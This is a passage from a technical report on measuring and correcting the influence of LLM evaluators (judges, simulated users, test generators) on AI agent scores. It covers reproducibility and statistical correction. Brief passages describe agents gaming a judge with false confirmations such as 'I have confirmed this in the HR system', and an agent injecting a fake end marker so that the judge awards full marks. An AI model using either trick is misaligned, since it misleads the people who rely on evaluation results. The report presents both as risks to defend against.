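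Two studies found no self-preference. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs* (2025), GPT-4o played a bargaining game alongside other models and also judged the reasoning behind every player's moves. Where its judgments differed from people's, it was no more lenient toward itself than toward the other players. The samples were small, and the study still recommends using a separate judge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used open models as judges that had to pick the correct account from several. On accounts written by a smaller Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.840 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.857, so Qwen had no advantage in judging its own family's text. This task has a correct answer, so it leaves less room for a judge's preferences than rating helpfulness does.

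### When the simulated user is the same model

The evidence about simulated users is more reassuring. *GAUGE* tested all 25 of its agents twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer and once with GPT-5.4. The judge's ranking correlated with the agents' actual success almost equally well both times (0.94 and 0.93).

Ng and colleagues also varied which model played the customer. The DeepSeek agent scored 3.64 with either DeepSeek or GPT-5 as the customer, and the GPT-5 agent scored 3.59 with GPT-5 and 3.53 with DeepSeek. Scores changed most for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was unrelated to either simulator, rising from 2.73 with GPT-5 to 3.23 with DeepSeek. The choice of simulator affected scores, but the DeepSeek and GPT-5 agents gained little or nothing from talking to their own model.

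Neither study used gpt-oss-120b. IBM notes that this model tends to ask for several details in a single question, while Llama asks for them one at a time. A simulated employee that also runs on gpt-oss-120b might well answer every part, but real employees often reply in a few words and could leave out a detail the agent needs, such as an end date.

### Tuning an agent against one judge

Teams also use an evaluator's scores to revise the agent. They run a test, change the agent's instructions, and keep the change if the score goes up. IBM tells teams moving to gpt-oss-120b to rewrite their instructions for it, then test and refine them repeatedly. If the same judge scores every round, the team gradually selects for whatever that judge rewards.

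If the HR agent fails ten cases, one change to its instructions might correct the date lookup in two of them. Another might make the agent end every reply with "I have confirmed this in the HR system", which leads the judge to pass four of the failures even though the answers are still wrong. A team going by the score would keep the second change. This can only happen where the judge's verdict decides the case, as with IBM's assertions, because strict matching would still reject a wrong date.

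Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that automatic tuning steers outputs towards such weaknesses. The judge's criteria only partly match what makes an answer good, and an optimiser concentrates on the differences because points are easiest to gain there. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises the results on 47 contract-analysis cases, where exploiting the judge produced a pass rate of 100%, compared with 68.1% (32 cases) for a clean baseline. Outputs also began to imitate the judge's phrasing.

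Wahi tried to improve a judge of code quality by revising its prompt over six rounds. Stricter definitions of each score, score caps for known defects and extra checking steps did not help much. In the sixth round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score instead of after, and exact agreement with the reference marks rose by 9.3 percentage points to 51.85%, a gain of five out of 54 code repositories. People had set the reference marks for only 15 of the 54, and a model calibrated on human marks had set the rest.

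Wahi tuned the judge on ten cases, and it overfit to them instead of learning to match human judgment in general. The tuning of the agents went wrong in the same way.

The damage from tuning an agent to a judge depends on what the judge has to decide. *GAUGE* compared two instructions for judging the same customer-service conversations, about 40% of which had failed. One judge saw only the messages and rated how satisfied a customer would feel, and 33% of the conversations it rated highly had failed. The other also saw the tool calls and the goal, and had to decide whether the agent had followed policy and solved the problem. Of the conversations it rated highly, 20% had failed. An agent tuned for the first judge could become more pleasant without becoming much more useful.

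Human ratings are no safer as a target. When three people rated 150 of the conversations without knowing the outcome, 57.5% of those they found satisfactory had failed, about the same rate as in the whole sample. In one set of runs, the researchers stopped the agent after six steps, so it never completed a task. The raters still gave it 4.64 out of 7, more than they gave most of the working versions.

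### Keeping the roles apart

Some people at IBM have raised the same concern. While designing a test-data generator for EvalAssist, their open-source tool for developing judging criteria, IBM researchers interviewed five colleagues who work on AI (*Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025). One worried that models would repeat their own patterns without revealing anything new. Another called generated data a "copy of a copy", in which each step can amplify bias, and preferred real examples or lightly edited ones.

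Five people from one company can't show how common the problem is, and not all of them avoided generated data. One regularly used a model to turn ten of a client's question-and-answer pairs into thirty.

EvalAssist lets users choose one model to generate test data and another to judge, and Santillán Cooper and colleagues call this good practice. In `evaluate`, IBM leaves the team to choose separate models for the simulated user and the judge.

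If a team can replace only one model, the test writer is probably the best choice when code compares the agent's tool calls with a reference. Shared errors were the largest cause of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, and no later step in the test corrects them. When assertions or rubrics decide the result, replacing the judge matters more. Replacing the simulated user seems less urgent, based on the two studies that varied it. The replacement should come from a different model family, because Awuni and colleagues found favouritism between models of the same family.

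If an on-premises installation offers only one model, staff can still write the expected dates and IDs themselves before seeing the model's values. For the HR agent, they would write four arguments per case, and they would need to know that 03/02/2025 means 3 February.

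## Can an evaluation be repeated exactly if its evaluator has open weights?

A team with an open-weight evaluator can repeat an evaluation exactly, but only if it also controls the software and hardware that run the model. Most teams use a hosted copy and control neither, though many of them don't need an exact repeat.

A team that wants to repeat an evaluation may be after any of three things:

- **The same output.** The simulated employee types the same words, and the judge returns the same verdict with the same reasoning.
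- **The same score.** The HR agent gets 78% again, even if some conversations went differently.
- **The same conclusion.** Another company, with its own machines, also finds that agent A is better than agent B.

It is very hard to get the same output from a whole agent test, because every message depends on the ones before it. Suppose a team runs 200 test cases with four simulated user messages each, and each message has a 98% chance of coming out the same on a second run. The chance that all four messages in one conversation repeat is 0.98⁴, or 92%. The chance that all 800 messages repeat is 0.98⁸⁰⁰, about one in ten million. The agent's own messages make an exact repeat even less likely, especially if the agent runs on a private model.

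Grading is much easier to repeat on saved trajectories, because the conversations are already fixed. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), four judges scored 792 saved agent runs. Switching judges changed the scores less than running the agent again. The judges' scores for the same run had an average standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 8.7 points between separate attempts by the same model at the same task.

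An evaluation can reach the same conclusion even when its individual scores vary between runs. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored the same 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of an answer's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the correlation between the average scores and the answers' intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. However, the answers came from three widely separated levels, so their order was easy to preserve.

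### When a hosted judge disappears

*AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), published in January, tests agents on 104 everyday tasks and uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. On 26 February, Google announced that it would shut down the preview version of that model on 9 March. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that this was less than the two weeks' notice Google promises.

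When Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on the benchmark in June for *OneDayAgent*, the official judge was no longer available to them, so they used Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same settings. On a run that both models had scored, Gemini gave a score 3.12 percentage points lower than the official judge's.

Their agent scored 82.1% under the new judge, while the best earlier agent had scored 79.9% under the old one. Zheng and colleagues argue that the comparison understates their agent's lead because the new judge is stricter. That is plausible, but the 3.12 points come from a single run, and a judge's strictness can differ between agents. Grading both agents with the original judge would settle the question, but nobody outside Google can do that now. If the benchmark had used an open-weight judge, anyone with a copy of the weights could grade both agents with it.

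A hosted judge can also change without disappearing. According to Google's changelog, requests for the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview whose name ended in 03-25 went to a newer preview from 6 May 2025, and to the final version from 26 June. A team that had put the dated name in its configuration to keep the judge fixed would have used three different models in three months.

A downloaded copy prevents both problems if the team keeps the files. A model's name is not enough to identify the copy, because developers release updates under similar names. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, identified each of their open-weight judges by a revision hash, a code that refers to one exact version of the files. Even a small update can affect a judge's scoring. In one of their comparisons, after the judge changed from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of its scores for 300 research proposals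 were a single value.

### Why temperature 0 does not fix the output

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each step it computes a score *z* for every possible token, and the temperature *T* determines how the scores become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

A lower temperature gives more of the probability to the token with the highest score. At temperature 0 the software takes that token, so the output should always be the same, but only if the scores are exactly the same each time.

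The computer calculates each score by adding many numbers, rounding as it goes. In a common 16-bit format, the next number after 2048 is 2050, and 2048 + 1 rounds to 2048. As a result, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. The order of the additions can depend on how many requests the server is processing together (batching), so another customer's request can slightly change the scores behind a judge's verdict.

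A rounding difference matters when two tokens are nearly tied, because it can put "fail" ahead of "pass". In a longer reply, one different token early on can lead the model to a different line of reasoning. The effect can be larger in a mixture-of-experts model such as gpt-oss-120b, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A tiny difference can send a token to another sub-network (tianpan.co, 2026).

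Software can avoid the problem by always adding the numbers in the same order. *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a test in which this made all 1,000 completions identical but increased the run time from 26 seconds to 42. A team that runs its own evaluator overnight could easily accept that delay.

Setting a seed fixes the random choices a model makes at higher temperatures, but it doesn't affect rounding, so outputs can still differ. OpenAI's hosted service can return a fingerprint that helps users notice changes to its systems. Even when the fingerprint, seed and settings all match, OpenAI promises only that outputs "will mostly be identical".

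### How often do verdicts change?

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0. For some borderline items, up to about half of the verdicts disagreed across 20 identical runs.

Tamba then set the temperature to 0 and forced the judge to take the highest-scoring token. The verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items still flipped between pass and fail. Seven difficult items can't show how often ordinary verdicts change, but they do show that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same verdict every time. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support that setting.

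*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that some judges changed their votes even at temperature 0 when choosing the safer of two answers. They did this when they rated the two answers about equally safe, so either vote was defensible. A pass-or-fail test of an agent has the same weakness in borderline cases, where a tiny numerical difference can turn a pass into a fail.

A few unstable verdicts may have little effect on the overall score. Suppose the judge has a 50% chance of passing each of 10 borderline agent runs out of 200, and its other 190 verdicts never change. The number of passes among the 10 has a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 1.6 runs, which is 0.8 percentage points of the score. The team would get nearly the same score each time, but a developer investigating a failure among those 10 runs might find that the judge passes it when the evaluation is repeated.

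Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often judges change their minds across 29 tasks. Two judges compared the same two answers to each task 50 times. The flip rate is the share of trials that differ from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (trials with the most common verdict / all trials)

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Most of the flips came from a minority of tasks. About 28% of tasks had a flip rate above 20%, and the highest rate was 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

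The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. If a judge prefers one answer in 86% of trials and the other in 14%, two independent trials disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. These are private models on OpenAI's servers, so the figures don't show how an open-weight judge would behave on a team's own machine. Yagubyan also chose pairs of answers that were close in quality and varied their order. Some flips could therefore come from a preference for answers in a particular position, which would remain even if the computation were perfectly repeatable.

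### A grading prompt that changes every time

In Inspect, the judge's prompt can prevent an exact repeat. According to UK AISI, the default prompt puts the agent's answer between two markers that contain a random eight-character code, and Inspect creates a new code for every grading request.

The code is there for security. An agent could write a fake end marker in its answer, followed by text telling the judge to award full marks. Because Inspect creates the code after the agent has answered, the agent can't include it in a fake marker.

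The disadvantage is that the judge never gets exactly the same prompt twice, so re-scoring a saved log may give different grades, even at temperature 0 on a computer that always rounds the same way. Inspect also can't reuse stored grades, because it reuses them only when the prompts are identical.

A team can write its own prompt without the random code, but this loses some of the protection. A reasonable compromise is for the team to wait until the agent has finished all its runs, then choose one secret code and use it in the markers for every grading request. The agent can't have known the code during its runs, and the prompts stay the same if the team grades the runs again. This works if the judge sees only the final answer, but Inspect's option for including the whole conversation adds its own new random code.

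Sampling settings also affect whether an evaluation can be repeated. Inspect uses the provider's defaults for the judge, which are often a temperature of 1.0 and no seed. Fixing the temperature may make some hosted judges less accurate. GPT-6 Luna, for example, reasons before it answers by default, and Inspect ignores the temperature setting when reasoning is on, so the team has to switch reasoning off to set the temperature to 0.

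### The same weights in different software

A model's weights are only data. A separate program, the inference engine, loads them and produces the text. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on several engines with the same weights, precision, prompts and type of graphics processor. They used temperature 0 and processed one request at a time, so batching had no effect. These are the results for two of the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

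| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5% | 90.8% |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 90.5% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 90.5% |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 90.5% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 90.5% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 90.8% |

The engine made almost no difference to Qwen3 4B, but the DeepSeek model scored 16.6 points lower on Ollama than on the reference engine. Most of that gap came from two of Ollama's defaults. Ollama added a token marking the start of the text, even though the researchers had already formatted the prompt, and removing it raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a penalty for repeating words, which harms step-by-step reasoning, and switching it off raised accuracy by 11.7 points.

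A team can fix such differences once it knows about them. Differences caused by the methods engines use to run faster are harder to remove. For example, many engines store their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it, which changes the order of the additions. Switching this off in Ollama changed the DeepSeek model's accuracy on a science test by 3.5 points, a net change of seven questions out of 198. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing one component of an engine altered the text of 39% to 55% of answers.

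On the mathematics and science tests, transformers, SGLang and Ollama each gave exactly the same accuracy in all twelve repeats. vLLM's scores varied, in one case by about 2.6 points around an average of 69.3%. A team can therefore realistically expect to repeat a score exactly on its own machine, depending on the engine.

The five models ranked in the same order as on the reference engine in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test. The exception involved two models with similar scores. Pape and colleagues tested models of up to 30 billion parameters and had them answer questions rather than act as judges, so changing the engine could affect the verdicts of a larger judge such as gpt-oss-120b differently.

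Numerical precision may also differ. Many teams store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, a method called quantization. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reviewed published tests of mid-sized open models and found that most of the resulting changes in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Two groups had tested Qwen3-14B with four-bit weights on GSM8K, and one found a loss of about 1 point while the other found a gain of about 4. Their scores for the model before quantization differed by 20.8 points, so the way each group ran the test mattered far more than the precision.

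### The same weights at different hosts

A team that uses a hosted copy of an open-weight model usually can't inspect any of this. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 15 companies that host IBM's default evaluator. It combines tests of tool calling, difficult exam questions and long documents, and gives each host's accuracy as a percentage of a reference copy's. These are some of the results from autumn 2026:

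| Host | Accuracy relative to the reference |
|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% |
| Baseten | 100% |
| Microsoft Azure | 97% |
| Groq | 90% |
| Together AI | 81% |
| Google Vertex | 78% |

IBM offers the model through Bedrock and Groq, so two teams could both report gpt-oss-120b as their judge but use copies that perform differently. The comparison has no figure for IBM's own watsonx.ai. None of the tests measures judging, but a copy that makes more mistakes with long documents may also miss more in a long trajectory.

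A host's results can also change over time, as Bedrock's did while the published weights stayed the same. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, drew attention to an early version of the comparison less than two weeks after OpenAI released the model. At that time, Bedrock was 6.3 points behind the leading host on a science test, according to Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*. It now has the highest figure of all 15 hosts. The tests are different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Durner also notes that Bedrock's accuracy later improved.

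Lower precision may explain some of the differences between hosts. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120b. On average, the six that used eight-bit numbers scored 5.5 points lower than the 13 that used sixteen-bit numbers on one mathematics test, and 9 points lower on a harder one. These figures may not be fully reliable, because the paper gives the largest gap on the harder test as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another. It also treats the versions at Groq and Cerebras as full-quality references, whereas Artificial Analysis puts them at 90% and 92%.

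Some teams use a routing service, which passes each request to one of several hosts. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested one such service, OpenRouter, on a task much like an evaluator's. Eight open-weight models labelled the political ideology of sentences from British election manifestos, 100 times per sentence at temperature 0. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels were identical every time.

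Choosing a single host would have had limited benefit, because for five of the eight models most of the variation arose within individual hosts. Limiting the hosts is still a sensible precaution. *ArcANE* (2026), which used an open-weight judge through OpenRouter, allowed only two named hosts and prevented the router from falling back on any other.

Bugs and instabilities at hosting companies are another risk. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls them the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for newer models. A team that uses a newly released evaluator could therefore repeat part of its test a few weeks later.

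### What another team needs

Researchers often leave out details needed to repeat their work. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers whose authors had run open-weight models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers without code, only 36% named the inference engine. Of the 5,638 usable code repositories, 1,778 had no list of the software versions they needed.

This is what a team would need to keep for an evaluation with an open-weight evaluator:

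| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the model's files and a hash of each one |
| Serving software | The engine's exact version and options, the numerical precision and the hardware |
| Prompts | The full text sent to each evaluator model, including the chat template |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, repetition penalty, length limit and level of reasoning |
| Test cases | The exact files used, with their references and the data behind the tools |
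| Trajectories | Every message, tool call and tool output |
| Verdicts | The judge's complete reply for each case, as well as the score |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file does. The chat template formats a conversation as the single text a model reads, including the special tokens that mark who is speaking. It belongs in the record because one extra token lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 7 points on Ollama.

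For a hosted evaluator, the team can't record the weights or the serving software. It can record the host, the exact model name, the date and any fingerprint the host returns, and should treat the score as valid for that date. IBM's `EVAL_MODEL` setting, with the value `bedrock/openai.gpt-oss-120b-1:0`, identifies the host and the model, but not the engine or precision Amazon was using on the day of the test.

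The saved trajectories are probably the most useful item, because they let another team check the judge without running the agent. They also help explain a change in the score. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compared two runs of a test in which a model judged code. Both the answers and the judging could have changed between the runs, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. Grading both sets of answers with one fixed judge would isolate the change in the answers.

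A company that wants to share its HR agent's trajectories should use invented employees such as nwaters from the start. Before sharing the record, it can have another staff member set up the judge from the record alone and grade 20 of the saved runs. If several verdicts differ from the original ones, the record is probably missing a setting.

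## How can the effect of the evaluator be measured and corrected?

A team can measure how much a score depends on the evaluator by replacing one evaluator model at a time and keeping everything else the same. If people label a sample of runs as good or bad, the team can estimate how often its judge is wrong and use that estimate to correct the agent's pass rate. The correction is less reliable for comparing two agents, because a judge may make different mistakes with each.

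### Changing one role at a time

| Role to test | What stays the same | What has to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Trajectories, references and grading prompt | The grading |
| User simulator | Test cases, agent and judge | The conversations and the grading |
| Test-case generator | User stories, tools, agent, simulator and judge | Everything |

The judge is the cheapest role to test. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, Inspect can grade a saved log without running the agent again, and by default it keeps the old scores next to the new ones. An option listed in UK AISI's *inspect score* replaces only the judge:

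```
inspect score logs/timeoff.eval \
    --model-role grader=openai/gpt-6-luna
```

This won't work if the task hardcodes a judge. Promptfoo's *Command line* lists a similar pair of options, `--model-outputs` for saved outputs and `--grader` for the judge. The saved file is a list of output texts, so this method suits final replies better than tool calls. In IBM's framework, a team can change only the judge through `evaluation_config`, but a new `evaluate` run also produces new conversations. To avoid that, the team could write a script that sends the saved transcripts to the other judge with the same grading prompt.

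The comparison should include only runs that both judges graded. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* notes that a grader can fail to produce a verdict, which may change how many runs the score is based on. If a new judge returns unreadable output for the ten hardest runs, its pass rate could rise only because those runs drop out.

Testing the simulator takes new conversations, and these vary by chance. For a fixed budget, it is usually better to run many cases a few times each than a few cases many times. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, show why with a formula for the variance of an average score over *n* cases with *T* runs each:

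variance = σ²_between / n + σ²_within / (nT)

The first term reflects differences in difficulty between cases, and only more cases can reduce it. In one example, 100 cases with 4 runs each gave a standard error 68% smaller than 10 cases with 40 runs each.

The team tests the generator by giving two models the same user stories and comparing the references before running the agent. If the references for a story disagree, one may be wrong, or the story may have two valid solutions, so a person should read it. In the invented example of 03/02/2025, a generator that read the date the British way, as 3 February, would have exposed the error. A model may also write different cases on a second attempt, so it helps to generate two sets with each model.

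These experiments can miss effects that depend on a combination of roles, such as a judge being lenient when the same model played the user. Testing two models in each of the three roles takes eight combinations. A team that can run only one extra test could replace all three models at once, and look for the cause only if its conclusion changes.

### A general shift or an interaction?

Suppose two HR agents complete 100 runs each, and an old judge and a new judge grade the same runs. The invented scores below show two possible outcomes. In both, the new judge's scores are 8 points lower on average.

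| | Old judge | New judge: general shift | New judge: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 72% | 68% |
| Agent B | 76% | 68% | 72% |
| A's lead, in points | +4 | +4 | −4 |

If changing the judge causes a general shift, both agents lose 8 points and A stays ahead. If there is an agent-by-judge interaction, A loses 12 points and B loses 4, so B overtakes A. Apart from chance, only an interaction can reverse the order. Its size here is the difference between the two losses, 8 points.

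To see whether chance could explain the result, the team can look at the individual verdicts that changed. Suppose the new judge fails 14 of A's runs that the old judge passed, and passes 2 that it failed. For B, the numbers are 8 and 4. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for comparing two agents on the same tasks, also works for two judges on the same runs. If *b* verdicts change in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

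χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

This gives 7.6 for A and 0.75 for B. Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level, so the judges differ significantly on A but not on B. This doesn't show that the new judge treats the agents differently, because B's true loss could be nearly as large as A's. The 8-point interaction has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. With 400 runs per agent and the same proportions, the standard error would be 2.6 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

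More test cases make an interaction easier to detect, but they don't remove it. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments of chat answers and separated the variation due to the systems, the questions, the judges and their combinations. As the number of questions grows, the reliability of one judge's scores approaches a limit:

σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_system×judge)

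Here σ²_system is the variance between systems, and σ²_system×judge is the variance due to the interaction between system and judge. With six current models as judges, the limit was 0.798 for questions from MT-Bench and between 0.83 and 0.93 for three other sets. A single judge therefore could not quite reach 0.8, a common target, on MT-Bench with any number of questions.

These limits apply to judges that scored each answer from 0 to 5. When judges compared two answers directly, the limit rose to 0.986, but an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. A prompt's effect can also depend on what the judge is grading. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating language learners' responses, separately estimates how much prompts and models shift all the scores and how much they change the ranking.

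A team that repeats gradings to measure random variation should turn off caching, which returns a stored response instead of running the model again. Anand found that caching initially made 99.8% of repeated gradings come back identical, which would have made every judge look consistent.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose an agent succeeds in 72% of its runs, and two judges with different error rates grade them:

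| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of good runs passed) | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity (share of bad runs failed) | 80% | 95% |
| Good runs passed, as a share of all runs | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| Bad runs passed, as a share of all runs | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Observed pass rate | 74.0% | 62.6% |

A team that requires 70% before release would approve the agent with the lenient judge and reject it with the strict one. If the team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back to the true rate. As in the earlier formula for a measured pass rate,

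observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the lenient judge, this is (0.740 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.75, or 72%. For the strict judge, it is 0.576 / 0.80, also 72%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way.

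Subtracting a fixed number of points would not work, because the size of the error depends on the agent. The lenient judge adds 2 points to this agent's score. It would add 10 points for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, giving it 50%, and none for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs equally often. As J approaches 0, the verdicts contain less information about the runs, and at 0 the correction is impossible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore states that the method requires a judge that does better than random guessing.

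*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared a full human review with the automatic pass-or-fail check for a real agent that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 test conversations, but people confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Any check that passes everything has a J of 0, and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0.

The judge had reported many of the problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the order confirmation or the cart. But its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. The final check didn't use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a failed hard-coded test. Before estimating error rates, a team should therefore use a few runs it knows are bad to confirm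 that the judge's verdict affects the final score.

### How many runs should people label?

In practice, the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have labelled. Suppose HR staff label 100 earlier runs as 72 good and 28 bad, and the lenient judge's verdicts on them match its error rates above. The judge then grades 200 new runs and passes 74%. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

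variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

where *o* is the observed rate, *t* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The judge grades *n* new runs, and people have labelled *m*₁ good runs and *m*₀ bad ones. In this example the standard error is 5.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 83%. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples, which this calculation leaves out.)

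That interval is too wide to tell whether the agent meets a 70% requirement. If staff labelled 100 of the new runs and ignored the judge, the interval would be narrower, at 72% plus or minus 9 points. Using the judge gives a narrower interval than this only if it grades more than about 560 new runs. Even with an unlimited number of new runs, the interval would be plus or minus 7 points, because the judge's error rates are estimated from only 100 labelled runs.

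Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% before it can beat the same amount of human labelling. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of chat questions. In another of their examples, the judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the observed rate is 30%, and an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 labels.

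These comparisons leave out the labelling that the correction can save when the agent changes. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the team can reuse its labels after the agent improves, even though the share of good runs has changed. With human labelling alone, staff would have to label new runs for each version.

The mix of labelled runs also affects precision. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, the team would label about 41 bad runs and 59 good ones for the lenient judge, which would narrow the interval only slightly. The team can find more bad runs by labelling runs from a weaker agent, but it shouldn't select runs by the judge's verdict. If staff mostly label runs that the judge failed, they will see few of the bad runs it wrongly passed, and its specificity will look too high.

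*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the method to 65,704 pairs from different reviewers of scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 classified as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 97%). To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers drew new samples of papers and of GPT-5.4's errors 10,000 times and corrected the rate each time. This accounts for the small number of labels, but it assumes that the error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs.

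### Why each agent needs its own error rates

That assumption is riskier when a team compares two agents. If it corrects both scores with the same error rates, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected gap is

(observed rate of A − observed rate of B) / J

Since J is between 0 and 1 for any useful judge, the correction widens the gap but never reverses it. If the judge puts the wrong agent ahead, the corrected result will be further from the truth.

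Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in points under two judges:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
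| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers divides the raw gap of −11.5 points by Qwen's J of 0.528, which gives −21.8 points.

Separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the intervals were far too wide to be useful. For Mistral Large, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, was the only method that put the right model ahead. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

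estimate = human pass rate on labelled runs + λ × (judge's pass rate on new runs − judge's pass rate on labelled runs)

If staff pass 72% of an agent's labelled runs, and the judge passes 75% of those runs and 77% of the new ones, PPI++ adds up to 2 points to the 72%, depending on the weight λ. For a poor judge, λ is close to 0, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the staff's labels. But PPI++ needs labelled runs from the agent under test, and even here it made Gemma's lead about three times too large.

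The true gap between the models in mathematics was only 0.3 points, and the judges' error rates didn't clearly differ between the two models. Even so, correcting both scores with the same error rates put Qwen ahead by 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. If J is low or differs a lot between the models, the team should make a weaker claim rather than pick the estimate it prefers.

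For the HR agent, this means labelling runs from each candidate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 labelled examples for each side of a comparison were too few for a precise corrected result. It also used a simpler check, which counts how many of the evaluator's verdicts would have to change to erase a difference. In one comparison, changing seven of 600 verdicts was enough. A team whose preferred agent leads by so little can treat the two agents as tied without labelling any runs.

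### Do panels of judges help?

Several judges might seem safer than one. If two judges each err on 10% of runs and their errors are independent, both err on only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of runs. But models often find the same runs difficult. If each judge errs with probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both err is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

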